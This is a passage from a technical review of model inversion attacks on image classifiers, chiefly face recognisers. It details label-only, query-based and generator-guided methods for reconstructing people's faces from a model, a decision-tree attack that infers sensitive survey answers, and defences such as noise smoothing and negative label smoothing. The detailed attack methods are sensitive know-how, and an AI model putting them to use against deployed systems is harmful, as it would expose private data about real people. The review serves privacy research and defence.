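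On a face recogniser for 1,000 celebrities, BREP-MI reached an attack accuracy of 75.7 per cent. On the same 300 targets, the white-box attacks KEDMI and GMI reached 82 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. On two smaller face collections, BREP-MI reached 66 per cent against KEDMI's 62 on one, and 36 per cent against KEDMI's 48 on the other.

The results by sphere size also bear on the slope claim. Attack accuracy rose steadily from 23 per cent for the centres of spheres of radius 2 to 80 per cent at radius 12.6, so distance from the boundary is a good guide to resemblance over most of the search. Accuracy fell to 70 per cent at radius 16.3, which looks like the overshoot past the class mean in a linear model, but only 61 of the 300 searches reached that radius. Kahla and colleagues first attributed the fall to errors in the estimated direction. In the conference version, they suggested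 instead that the search had begun to fit meaningless quirks of the attacked model.

A small test on handwritten digits helps separate the model's contribution from the generator's. The attacker had public examples only of the digits 5 to 9 and attacked a model trained on 0 to 4. The search for 0 began with something like a 6 and ended with something closer to a 0. The attack succeeded for four of the five digits, including 3, for which the starting image was noise.

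### Training a differentiable substitute

An attacker can also use the labels to train a second model and differentiate that one. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, tried the obvious version by having the target model label public photographs and training a copy on those labels. A white-box attack on the copy reached only 5.9 per cent. Few public faces resemble some of the private people, so the copy had few examples of those classes.

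Their solution is a generator that takes a name as well as random numbers. The target model labels the generated faces, and a classifier learns from those labels. The generator then learns from the classifier to produce faces that fit the requested name. As training goes on, the rarer classes get more examples. With the same white-box attack, accuracy rose to 42 per cent. A stronger white-box attack on three substitutes at once reached 93.9 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent for BREP-MI in the same tests.

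This is surprising because the substitute has to be confident about the right images, and the labels contain no confidences. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that networks first learn patterns shared by many images, so both models tend to become most confident about images that show those patterns clearly. In their measurements, images with high confidence under the substitute seldom had low confidence under the target. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that networks learn simple class statistics before complicated ones. The substitute's gradient can therefore be useful even though the attacker never observes the target's gradient.

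*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) also drops the search. It trains a diffusion model, another kind of image generator, on public images labeled by the target model. The attacker then gives the diffusion model random noise and a label, and it generates an image.

### Searching fewer directions

If a service does return scores, the attacker can cut the cost by searching a smaller space. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, describe every face as an average face plus a weighted sum of 1,024 eigenfaces, which are the main patterns of variation in a public photo collection. The attacker searches over the list of weights $c$. Each step picks a random direction $u$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, and asks for the score $S$ on both sides:

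$$g = k\,\frac{S(c+u) - S(c-u)}{2\sigma}\,u, \qquad k = 1024 .$$

For small $u$, the difference in scores is about $2u^\top\nabla S$, so $g$ averages to a multiple of the true gradient. A single estimate is very noisy, but it takes two queries regardless of the number of dimensions. The full search takes about 20,000 steps, or 40,000 queries, which is slightly fewer than computing two pixel-by-pixel gradients of the 2015 images would require. At 70 milliseconds a query, the search would take 47 minutes.

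Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether a recognition system would match the reconstructed face to a different photograph of the same person. The attacked system was correct on 99.78 per cent of pairs, compared with 99.83 per cent for real photographs. An independent system was correct on 92.2 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent for real photographs. The independent system's similarity scores stopped improving after 20,000 to 25,000 steps, while the attacked system's scores kept rising.

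The scores in this attack measure how closely an image matches an enrolled person, and the system need not have been trained on that person. The experiment is strong evidence that a search can succeed without derivatives, but it does not test whether training stores class averages. The attack also needs finely graded scores, and a limit on queries could make it impractical.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, use class confidences to guide a search through a generator's latent codes. A program called an agent proposes a code and receives a high reward when the target class's confidence is high and well above every other class's. In the main experiments, the agent makes 40,000 one-step attempts per person, each involving one image, which implies about 40,000 queries. The agent also learns to predict the reward from the code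 and improves its proposals by differentiating that prediction, so this method too relies on a differentiable substitute.

The agent beat the white-box KEDMI on two of three networks, by 79.3 per cent to 74.1 and 80.4 to 76.5, and lost on the third, 65.9 to 70.3. Gradients are still valuable, since KEDMI reached 92.5 per cent elsewhere with the logit loss. But the choice of search method can matter more than how detailed the classifier's output is. In the three-network tests, a genetic algorithm using confidences reached 53.0 per cent on the first network, while BREP-MI reached 72.1 using only labels. *PPO-MI* (2025) applies a different reinforcement learning algorithm to the same problem and reports that it needs fewer queries.

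| Search | Output used | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel differences, 2015 hidden-layer network | Confidences | 64 million per person | Estimated cost only |
| Reinforcement learning | Confidences | About 40,000 per person | 79.3% attack accuracy |
| Eigenface search | Similarity scores | About 40,000 per person | 92.2% verification accuracy on an independent system |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 10,000 to 16,000 per person | 75.7% attack accuracy |
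| Substitute models | Labels | 12.7 million in total | 93.9% attack accuracy |

The query counts are only roughly comparable. BREP-MI's stopping rule alone uses 32,000 labels per person, so the lower figure must come from a search that stops early. Nguyen and colleagues counted 18 million queries for a complete BREP-MI attack, or 60,000 per person if they attacked the same 300 people. Their own attack used 12.7 million, which would be 42,000 per person under the same assumption. That total does not grow with the number of targets, because one set of substitutes covers all 1,000 people.

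A differentiable model therefore makes the search easier, but the leak does not require one, because each of these attacks recovers information from outputs that depend on the person's face.

### An attack on a model with no slope

Decision trees illustrate the same point without any search. A tree applies a series of tests to each record and gives the same output for every record that reaches the same leaf. Small changes in the input usually don't change the output, so even someone who has the whole tree has no gradient to follow.

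Fredrikson and colleagues attacked two decision trees trained on survey answers and published on BigML, a web service for sharing models. The attacker wants to learn a person's answer to a sensitive question, such as whether they have ever cheated on a partner, and already knows their other answers. BigML's downloadable trees listed how many training records had followed each path. In about six milliseconds, the attack finds the paths that fit the known answers, weights them by these counts and by how common each sensitive answer is overall, and picks the more likely answer.

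In a survey of 332 people, the attack identified 21 per cent of those who had said they cheated, with no false positives. Without the counts, 86 per cent of its positive guesses were right. In a larger survey, about watching X-rated films, it again had no false positives but identified only 0.7 per cent of those who had answered yes. Always guessing "no" would have been right more often overall in that survey. The attack did much better on people whose answers were in the training data than on others.

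This leak differs from a class prototype because the attacker fills in one missing answer about a known person. But the tree stores facts about its training data as counts, and an attacker can use them even though the slope and gradient claims both fail.

### Making labels constant nearby

If labels leak through the position of the boundary, a defender might try to hide it. The method in *Robust Privacy* adds Gaussian noise to each incoming image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, the answer is the same for every image within a distance

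$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The experiment attacked 100 people with BREP-MI. Without protection the attack succeeded for 73 per cent of them. With 100 noisy copies per query, the results were:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 44% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 98.4% |
| 0.06 | 17% | 95.0% |
| 0.08 | 8% | 81.6% |

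At a noise level of 0.1, attack accuracy fell to 4 per cent. DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise during training, reduced attack accuracy to 17 per cent, but model accuracy was only 61.7 per cent. Randomly replacing some labels barely helped, leaving attack accuracy at 71 per cent and model accuracy at 95.4 per cent.

The defence worked against this attack, but it may reduce accuracy more than the table shows. Without the defence, the network scored 100 per cent on the 1,000 evaluation photographs, whereas Han and colleagues measured its accuracy at 89 per cent on test images. The evaluation photographs may therefore be easier to classify than new ones.

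According to *Robust Privacy*, the attacker loses the direction because probes within the radius all return the same label. This explanation is probably incomplete. BREP-MI enlarges its sphere whenever all the labels agree, and the protected radius is small. Even if the noisy copies agree 999 times in 1,000, $R$ is only 0.31 at the strongest noise level. In a 64 × 64 colour image with brightness from 0 to 1, spreading that distance over all 12,288 values changes each by less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Different generated faces are much further apart. The noise may work mainly by moving the boundaries, for instance if generated faces lose their labels under noise sooner than real photographs do. An attack designed for the smoothed model would help settle this, but the experiment used only BREP-MI with its recommended settings.

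The defence also does not stop an attacker from training a substitute model. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, an attacker trained a copy of the protected model from its labels. The copy became less accurate as the noise increased, but so did the protected model. *Robust Privacy* therefore excludes this kind of copying from what the defence is meant to prevent.

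## Why following the gradient often gives noise, and what an image prior adds

An attacker who has a deep network's weights can compute the input gradient exactly, and following it nearly always produces an image that the network classifies with high confidence. But that image usually looks like static, even when the network classifies real photographs well.

### Confident noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested this on AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They repeated the class-image search of Simonyan and colleagues, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and stopped when the network's confidence in the target class reached 99.99 per cent. Most of the results were unrecognisable, and Nguyen and colleagues call such pictures fooling images. A penalty on large pixel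 values made the results easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

Static can also get high confidence without the gradient. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" used an evolutionary search, which changes images at random and keeps the ones with the highest confidence. Against a network for handwritten digits, it produced static with 99.99 per cent confidence in fewer than 50 generations. Against a network trained on ImageNet, changing single pixels gave a median confidence of only 22 per cent after 20,000 generations. When the search built images from regular shapes and repeated patterns instead, the median rose to 88 per cent after 5,000 generations.

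Many of the patterned images contained pieces of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. This fits the earlier point that training keeps the features that separate classes. An image needs only those features to get a high score, and repeating them can raise the score further. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune deleted some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell a little.

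Some fooling images also fool other networks. A second ImageNet network that differed only in its random starting weights gave 64 per cent of the patterned images the same label as the first. Between two different architectures, the figure was 17 to 21 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. So an image can contain information about a class that several networks share, even if a person can't recognise anything in it.

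Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, turned this into an objection to model inversion. They argue that the search can end in "an unrepresented part of the input space", and that the attacker may then mistake a meaningless picture for private information. They still hold that any accurate model leaks something about its classes. Their own attack works when several people train a model together. One participant trains an image generator against the shared model while that model is still learning, and feeds the generated images back under a false label. The victim's copy of the model then has to learn finer details to tell real images from generated ones, and those details reach the attacker through the shared weights.

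### The term that a classifier leaves out

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $p(x \mid c)$ its probability among images of class $c$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The left side points towards typical images of the class, which the attacker wants to find. A classifier is trained to supply only the first term on the right. The second term points towards natural images in general, and without it nothing keeps the attacker's search among them.

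In the earlier one-pixel example, the search for class B ran past the class mean at $x = 1$. At that point, the log-confidence has a slope of 0.24, and $\log p(x)$ has a slope of −0.24 because images become rarer further out. The two slopes cancel, so a search that used both terms would stop at the class mean.

Could the logits contain the second term anyway? Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that cross-entropy does not require it. Take any function $g(x)$ and add it to every logit:

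$$\tilde z_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x) \quad\text{for every class } k.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all confidences and loss values unchanged, but it changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla_x g$, which can be anything. If we read $z_k(x)$ as the logarithm of the joint probability of image and class, up to a constant, then $g$ changes only the model's implied $p(x)$. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't constrain $p(x)$, which is the term the attacker lacks.

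The two-pixel classifier, for example, had weights (2, −2) for class 1 and (−2, 2) for class 2. Adding $g(x) = 6x_1 + 6x_2$ to both logits changes the weights to (8, 4) and (4, 8). An attacker who starts from grey and raises the first logit now brightens both pixels until the image is white, where the confidence is still 0.50.

An attacker who follows the cross-entropy gradient is unaffected, because that gradient depends on $w_1 - w_2$, which is still (4, −4). In general, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients whose weights add up to zero, so $\nabla_x g$ cancels. The argument applies instead to attacks on the raw logit, such as the class images of Simonyan and colleagues and the logit loss that improved several face attacks. Subtracting the average of all the logits removes $g$ and would protect those attacks from its effect too.

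Weight decay also leaves little room for $g$ in trained networks. It pushes the last layer's weight vectors towards a sum of zero, as explained in the section on deep networks, so the average logit is nearly constant. This may be one reason attacks on raw logits work well in practice.

However, two networks with almost identical losses everywhere can have very different gradients, so an attacker who follows the gradient can go in a different direction on each network. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a fine ripple, $\epsilon \sin(m x_1)$, to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but changes its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the slope can change by 10, while the slope at grey in the two-pixel example is only 2.

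Researchers can also deliberately shape input gradients through training. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes networks trained with an extra loss term that pushed the input gradients towards an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner of every image. These networks were as accurate as those trained with cross-entropy alone.

This leaves the question of why ordinary networks have any recognisable structure in their gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that their logits happen to approximate the density of each class's images. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra terms that improved or worsened the approximation. They then raised each class's logit from a random start and asked an independent classifier to name the results:

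| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Better density approximation | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Worse density approximation | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The first and third networks differ by three points on real photographs and by 43 points on generated ones, which is strong evidence that a network's accuracy does not determine what its prototypes look like. The evidence for the density explanation is more mixed, because the best result came from the gradient penalty, which does not involve density. None of the four networks produced realistic images.

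### Searching through a generator

Most attacks on deep face recognisers get the missing term from public photographs. *The Secret Revealer* introduced the standard two-stage method.

In the first stage, the attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on faces of people outside the private dataset. Its discriminator $D$ learns to score real photographs higher than generated ones, while its generator $G$ learns to produce images that $D$ scores highly. The attack also rewards $G$ when different codes produce different features in the attacked network, since otherwise that network could not distinguish the generated faces.

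In the second stage, the attacker fixes all the networks and searches for the code that minimises

$$-D(G(v)) - \lambda \log p_c(G(v)), \qquad \lambda = 100.$$

The first part is the realism term, which is low when the discriminator classifies the image as a photograph. The second is the identity loss, which is the cross-entropy for the target person. The search takes 1,500 steps from each of five random codes and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss. The two parts correspond to $\log p(x)$ and $\log p(c \mid x)$ in Bayes' rule, though the discriminator's score is only a rough substitute for a log-probability. The generator also restricts the search to images it can produce.

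Training a new generator for every target is slow, and it works best if the public photographs resemble the private ones. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, therefore use a ready-made generator, StyleGAN2, which anyone can download. Their attack, PPA, works as follows:

1. It draws many random codes and keeps those whose images already score well for the target. In one later set-up, it kept 100 codes out of 2,000 per person.
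2. It converts each code to StyleGAN2's intermediate code, in which separate features of a face are less entangled, and searches over that.
3. At every step it crops and resizes the generated face to match the private photographs' format, and then takes a random crop. The image thus has to score well in many slightly different versions.
4. After the search, it makes random variations of each finished face and keeps the faces with the highest average confidence.

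PPA has no realism term. Struppek and colleagues argue that a discriminator would pull the images towards the style of the public photographs and away from the private ones. They also replace cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance to avoid the slowdown near full confidence. Fang and colleagues note that this loss uses a target value of 0.9999 instead of 1. The distance to a target of exactly 1 would be infinite.

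The random crops and the final selection are there because a generator can still produce fooling images. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that a classifier assigns to the same person with confidence close to 1. The faces differ strongly from one another, and none has that person's characteristic features. Such failures are harder to notice than static because each image looks like a plausible photograph of somebody.

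### The generator as a filter

Peng and colleagues found that the input gradients still looked like noise during these successful attacks. They argue that the generator discards most of that noise, which follows from the chain rule.

Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian at the current code. Its columns are images, one for each number in the code, and each column gives the change in the picture when that number goes up slightly. The gradient with respect to the code is

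$$\nabla_v L = J^\top \nabla_x L .$$

Each entry is the dot product of one column with the input gradient. A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient then changes the picture by approximately

$$G(v - \eta \nabla_v L) - G(v) \approx -\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x L .$$

The input gradient is the sum of a part that is a combination of the columns and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has a dot product of zero with every column, so it drops out, leaving only changes that the generator can make.

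Suppose that pictures have three pixels and that the generator has learned from public images to keep the first two equally bright. Its columns are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An input gradient of (3, −1, 1) has dot products of 2 and 1 with these columns, so the picture changes along (2, 2, 1). The gradient's contrast between the first two pixels has disappeared. In real photographs, such contrast between neighbouring pixels is the grain that classifiers tend to overweight.

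The filter also rescales what it keeps. The part of (3, −1, 1) that the generator can produce is (1, 1, 1), but the picture moved along (2, 2, 1) because the first column is longer than the second. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and call $JJ^\top$ an unnormalised projection. The filter favours changes that the generator is sensitive to, whether or not they matter for identity.

Their term for the effect, "denoising", is also slightly generous, because the filter can't separate noise from private information. If a person has a scar that the generator can't produce, the filter removes both the noise and the part of the gradient that would add the scar.

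### An alignment score

To measure how much of the gradient survives, Peng and colleagues define an alignment score. Let $P$ be the exact projection onto the generator's directions, without the rescaling. The score is

$$\frac{\|P\,\nabla_x L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection. It is 1 if the generator can follow the gradient completely and 0 if it cannot follow it at all.

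The baseline for a score is what a random direction would get. In $d$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random vector has on average $1/d$ of its squared length, so a generator with $k$ independent directions keeps on average $k/d$ of it, for a score of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In the three-pixel example the baseline is 0.82, so the score of 0.52 is worse than random. With 100 code numbers and a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, the baseline is 0.090. With StyleGAN's 512 numbers and a 224 × 224 image, it is 0.058.

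In real attacks, the scores stayed only slightly above these baselines throughout the search, although confidence rose steadily. So the generator discards almost all of the gradient, but what remains is enough to steer the search towards a recognisable person.

Peng and colleagues expected networks with better-aligned gradients to leak more. They took a face recogniser for 100 people and continued its training with an extra term that rewarded alignment. Since training happens before anyone attacks, they could not use the attacker's generator to measure it. They used the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, which has 256 directions at this image size and hence a baseline of about 0.144. They saved three versions along the way and attacked each with the same generator and the logit loss:

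| Network | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Squaring the scores gives the share of the gradient that the decoder can follow, about 3 per cent for the original and 11 per cent for network B. Attack accuracy rose by less than three points between those two networks, then fell by eleven with network C. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to network C's poorer generalisation, and they found the same rise and fall with another architecture. Networks A and B show that a model can become less accurate and leak more, which counts against the view that leakage simply follows predictive power. But the team ran one attack per network, so the rise is modest evidence for the alignment hypothesis.

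The extra training term also has a weakness because, to save computation, it rewards alignment of the sum of all the logits' gradients rather than each gradient. A network could change this sum without changing any confidence by adding the same function to every logit. A sum can also be better aligned than its parts. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) each score 0.71 against the horizontal axis, while their sum scores 1. When Peng and colleagues measured alignment during the attack on network B, it had risen, so the training did more than exploit these loopholes. However, the attack used the raw logit, and the cross-entropy gradient might have changed less.

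### Averaging the gradient

The alignment idea also led to a better attack that doesn't change the network. At each step, Peng and colleagues make 50 variations of the current image, compute the input gradient for each and pass the average back through the generator. The variations are copies with either random noise or small crops, flips and rotations.

The ripple from earlier shows why averaging should help. Averaging the slope of $\epsilon \sin(m x_1)$ over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies it by $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$. For $\sigma = 0.05$ and $m = 100$, this factor is about 0.000004. Slopes that persist over longer distances barely change.

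They added averaging to PPA, without its final selection step, and attacked three networks on each of two collections of celebrity photographs. Averaging over noisy copies raised attack accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points, while averaging over transformed copies raised it by 5.2 to 12.7 points, in one case from 81.5 to 93.8 per cent. The attacks took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. Against a network trained with the BiDO defence, transformed copies raised accuracy from 35 to 63 per cent, which suggests that the defence had worked partly by making the gradient noisier.

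The gains were less consistent at low resolution. With noisy copies, one attack's accuracy rose from 60 to 77 per cent when its generator was trained on the same photo collection as the private data, but fell by half a percentage point when the generator was trained on a different collection. Peng and colleagues suggest that adding noise makes poor reconstructions even less informative. Too much noise also reduced accuracy at high resolution, where the best noise level was about a tenth of the brightness range.

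Both kinds of averaging increased the alignment score, but alignment may not explain the whole gain. If a face keeps its label when cropped, flipped or rotated, that label is less likely to depend on a quirk at one exact position. Transformations therefore add some outside knowledge about images, namely that a small rotation does not change a person's identity.

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* reports that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image did not make them readable in networks whose gradients had been trained towards the top left corner. Averaging removes ripples that differ between copies, but it leaves any pattern that is the same in every copy.

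### How much of the face comes from the generator

A realistic reconstruction does not by itself show that a network has leaked a face, since the generator could draw realistic faces before the attack began. *The Secret Revealer* separates the two contributions with a comparison on 1,000 celebrities, none of whom appear in the generator's training photographs:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
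|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search without a generator | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generator without the attacked network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 28% | 44% | 46% |

The figures are attack accuracies for three face recognition networks. The attacked networks classified the pixel-search images as the intended people, but the evaluation classifier identified none of them correctly. The generator alone has no information about the target, so its score of zero is expected. The last row must therefore reflect information from the attacked network, which pixel search could not extract in a form that the evaluation classifier recognised.

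The pixel search did well on simpler images. It reached 40 per cent on handwritten digits, compared with 80 per cent for the full attack, and 14 per cent on chest X-rays, compared with 71 per cent.

Attack accuracy measures the face as a whole, but the generator and the attacked network contribute differently to each feature. *The Secret Revealer* also reports how often separate classifiers found the right attributes in the reconstructions. For sex, the generator alone was right 51 per cent of the time and the full attack 74 per cent. For glasses, the figures were 78 and 90 per cent. The attacked network thus added 23 points for sex and 12 for glasses, but an attacker looking at a single reconstruction cannot tell which features came from the network and which from the generator.

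The generator has the most influence where the network has learned the least. Struppek and colleagues note that to recognise a person, a network needs only a combination of features that nobody else in the dataset shares. If the eyebrows and jaw are enough, the weights may contain little about the nose, and the generator will supply one that is common among public faces. In their experiments, the generator also adds backgrounds, although the private photographs contain none.

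The choice of public photographs matters for the same reason. In *The Secret Revealer*, training the generator on photographs of a tenth as many people lowered attack accuracy by at most 7 points. Switching to a different photo collection, one with more sunglasses, reduced it by over 20. Aligning and cropping the faces recovered half or more of that loss. A similar style of photograph therefore mattered more than a large number of people, probably because the generator needs to provide only what faces have in common.

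### Natural images without a generator

The missing term doesn't have to come from a separate model trained on pictures. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained natural-looking images from CLIP without one. CLIP is a network trained to match photographs with captions. It turns an image or a text into a list of 512 numbers, and they searched for an image whose numbers point in the same direction as those of a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

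They change the way the search represents the image. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they write the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture up to the full 224 × 224 pixels, and adjust all the layers at once:

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}(P_r)\Big).$$

Here $P_r$ is the layer with $r \times r$ pixels, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and the tanh keeps brightness between 0 and 1. At each of 100 steps, the search averages gradients over 32 copies of the image, each with a random shift and added noise, and over three versions of CLIP.

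The layers have an effect like the generator's filter. In a two-pixel picture with one shared layer, one full-resolution layer and no tanh, a gradient of (3, −1) changes the full-resolution layer by (3, −1). The shared layer adds the two entries and changes both pixels by 2, so the picture changes by (5, 1). The brightness shared by both pixels triples from 1 to 3, while the contrast stays at 2 in each direction. In a full-size image, the coarsest layer adds up gradients from 50,176 pixels, so broad areas of light and shade grow much faster than grain. Unlike a face generator, the layers do not rule out any picture.

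Without the layers, shifts and noise, the same kind of search produced static. Adding shifts, noise and several models gave the images some structure, and adding the layers turned them into coherent scenes. The examples include recognisable national flags and views of Cambridge on a winter night. Fort and Whitaker show that coarse and fine detail occur in about the proportions typical of photographs, but otherwise they judge the results by eye.

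Their experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". They call the layers a "multi-resolution prior", so the method still has an image prior, though one that contains no pictures. Some versions of CLIP worked badly for no obvious reason. The search also needed extra captions with negative weights, for instance to stop the object's name from appearing as text in the picture.

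CLIP also differs from a private face recogniser in what it had to learn. It was trained on a wide variety of captioned images, and because captions describe whole scenes, learning to match them to images encourages it to store what scenes look like. A recogniser for 1,000 people only has to tell those people apart. The volcano pictures show that a network that was not trained to generate images can hold much more visual structure than you would guess from the static, and that a general preference for coarse detail can make that structure visible. Fort and Whitaker did not test whether the same layers would turn a face recogniser's static into a particular person's face.

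## How the shape of the confidence surface helps or stops the search

An image prior restricts where the attacker can search. A model's owner can instead change how confidence rises during the search, for example by changing the training labels. This allows a direct test of whether attacks work because confidence climbs gradually towards the class. If they do, a model whose confidence jumps early should be harder to invert, even if its weights hold just as much information about the person.

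### Softer and harder labels

Label smoothing mixes the usual training targets, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with a uniform distribution:

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{C},$$

where $y_k$ is the original target and $\alpha$ is the smoothing factor. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.3$, the targets (1, 0, 0) become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A negative factor has the opposite effect. With $\alpha = -0.3$ the targets are (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which no set of confidences can match.

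Each training image still changes the weights in proportion to its error, $t - p$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the target for the correct class is 0.91, so if the model gives that class a confidence of 0.95, the error is negative and the update lowers the confidence. When $\alpha$ is negative, the error on the correct class never falls below $-\alpha(1 - 1/C)$. For $\alpha = -0.05$ and several hundred classes, this minimum is about 0.05 however confident the model is, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

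In a linear classifier, this leftover error changes the direction of the weights. With ordinary labels, easy images soon have little effect on the weights, and long training on the earlier four-image example leads to weights in the direction (1, −2). With negative smoothing, all the correctly classified images end up with the same error, so the weights grow along the difference between the class means, (1, −1). This happens whenever that direction classifies every training image correctly. Negative smoothing then stores the class means more faithfully than ordinary training does, while turning the confidence into nearly a step at the boundary. If deep networks behave similarly, negative smoothing could stop an attack without removing any information from the weights.

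### What smoothing does to attacks

In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) first tested positive and negative label smoothing on small networks that sorted points in a plane into three classes. Their attack started from a point in one class and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in another class passed 95 per cent. With ordinary labels, the attack took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With a smoothing factor of 0.05, it took 3,113 steps and ended 0.65 units away. With a factor of −0.05, it took 53 steps and stopped near the boundary, far from the data. When they ran every search for 5,000 steps, the order of the distances stayed the same, so the stopping rule had not caused the differences.

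They then attacked face recognisers with PPA, the attack that searches through a ready-made face generator. The private photographs came from FaceScrub, with 530 people, or from the 1,000 people with the most pictures in CelebA, another celebrity collection. The table gives results for ResNet-152 networks:

| Training | FaceScrub: test accuracy | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | CelebA: test accuracy | CelebA: attack accuracy |
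|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Positive smoothing, 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Negative smoothing, −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

The evidence that positive smoothing increases leakage is modest. On FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose by less than a point, although the reconstructions were also closer to the private photographs, as measured by the features of a separate face network. Attack accuracy rose much more on CelebA, but the smoothed model was also eight points better at classification than the ordinary one. When Struppek and colleagues stopped training a positively smoothed CelebA model at 86.8 per cent test accuracy, attack accuracy was 76.6 per cent, lower than against the fully trained ordinary model. Higher classification accuracy may therefore explain much of the increase in leakage.

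Lower accuracy does not explain the effect of negative smoothing. Attacks on an ordinary FaceScrub model whose training was stopped at 91.7 per cent test accuracy still reached 89.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 14.3 per cent for the negatively smoothed model. *MIBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, found the same effect in a low-resolution test. Negative smoothing cut a weak attack's accuracy from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent, even though the defended model was slightly better at recognising faces.

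The protection from negative smoothing varies a lot with the network and the data. On CelebA, it reduced attack accuracy against a DenseNet-121 network only from 76.5 to 72.7 per cent. It also helped less when there were fewer photographs of each person. With ten FaceScrub pictures per person, attack accuracy fell from 43 to 33 per cent, while with forty it fell from 90 to 13 per cent.

### A failed search with the information still there

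Struppek and colleagues swapped the models one step at a time to find out whether negative smoothing disrupts PPA's choice of starting codes, its search or its final selection. When an ordinary model was used both to choose the starting codes and to run the search, attack accuracy was 83 per cent before the final selection. Using the negatively smoothed model only to choose the codes lowered this to 70 per cent, while using it only for the search lowered it to 17 per cent. The choice of model for the final selection made little difference.

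They also compared the input gradient at each step with the gradient at the previous step. The gradient kept roughly the same direction on ordinary and positively smoothed models, but it often turned by 90 degrees or more on the negatively smoothed model, so one step could undo the last. This happened with both cross-entropy and PPA's loss.

A low-resolution test on another network provides strong evidence that negative smoothing mainly damaged the slope of the confidence surface, and that the positions of the decision boundaries still revealed the faces. The reinforcement-learning attack, which uses confidences, fell from 52 to 19 per cent. BREP-MI, which uses only labels to move away from the decision boundary, went from 49.0 to 48.7 per cent. If the defence had removed the information about a person's face, every kind of attack should have become less successful.

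### Confidence in strangers

Negative smoothing is one of several defences with this side effect. *Confidently Wrong* compares it with two others that work differently. *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (2022) introduced BiDO, which trains the network's internal features to depend less on the input image and more on the label. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024) introduced MIDRE, which blanks out a random region of each training photograph so that the model rarely processes a whole face.

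The team measured each model's highest confidence on photographs of people outside its training set. A good recogniser should be unsure about them. On FaceScrub, the average was 0.42 for an ordinary model, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for negative smoothing. The team then trained eight versions of each defence with different settings but similar test accuracy. Within each defence, versions with higher confidence on strangers' photographs tended to have lower attack accuracy, with correlations of −0.96 for BiDO, −0.94 for MIDRE and −0.91 for negative smoothing.

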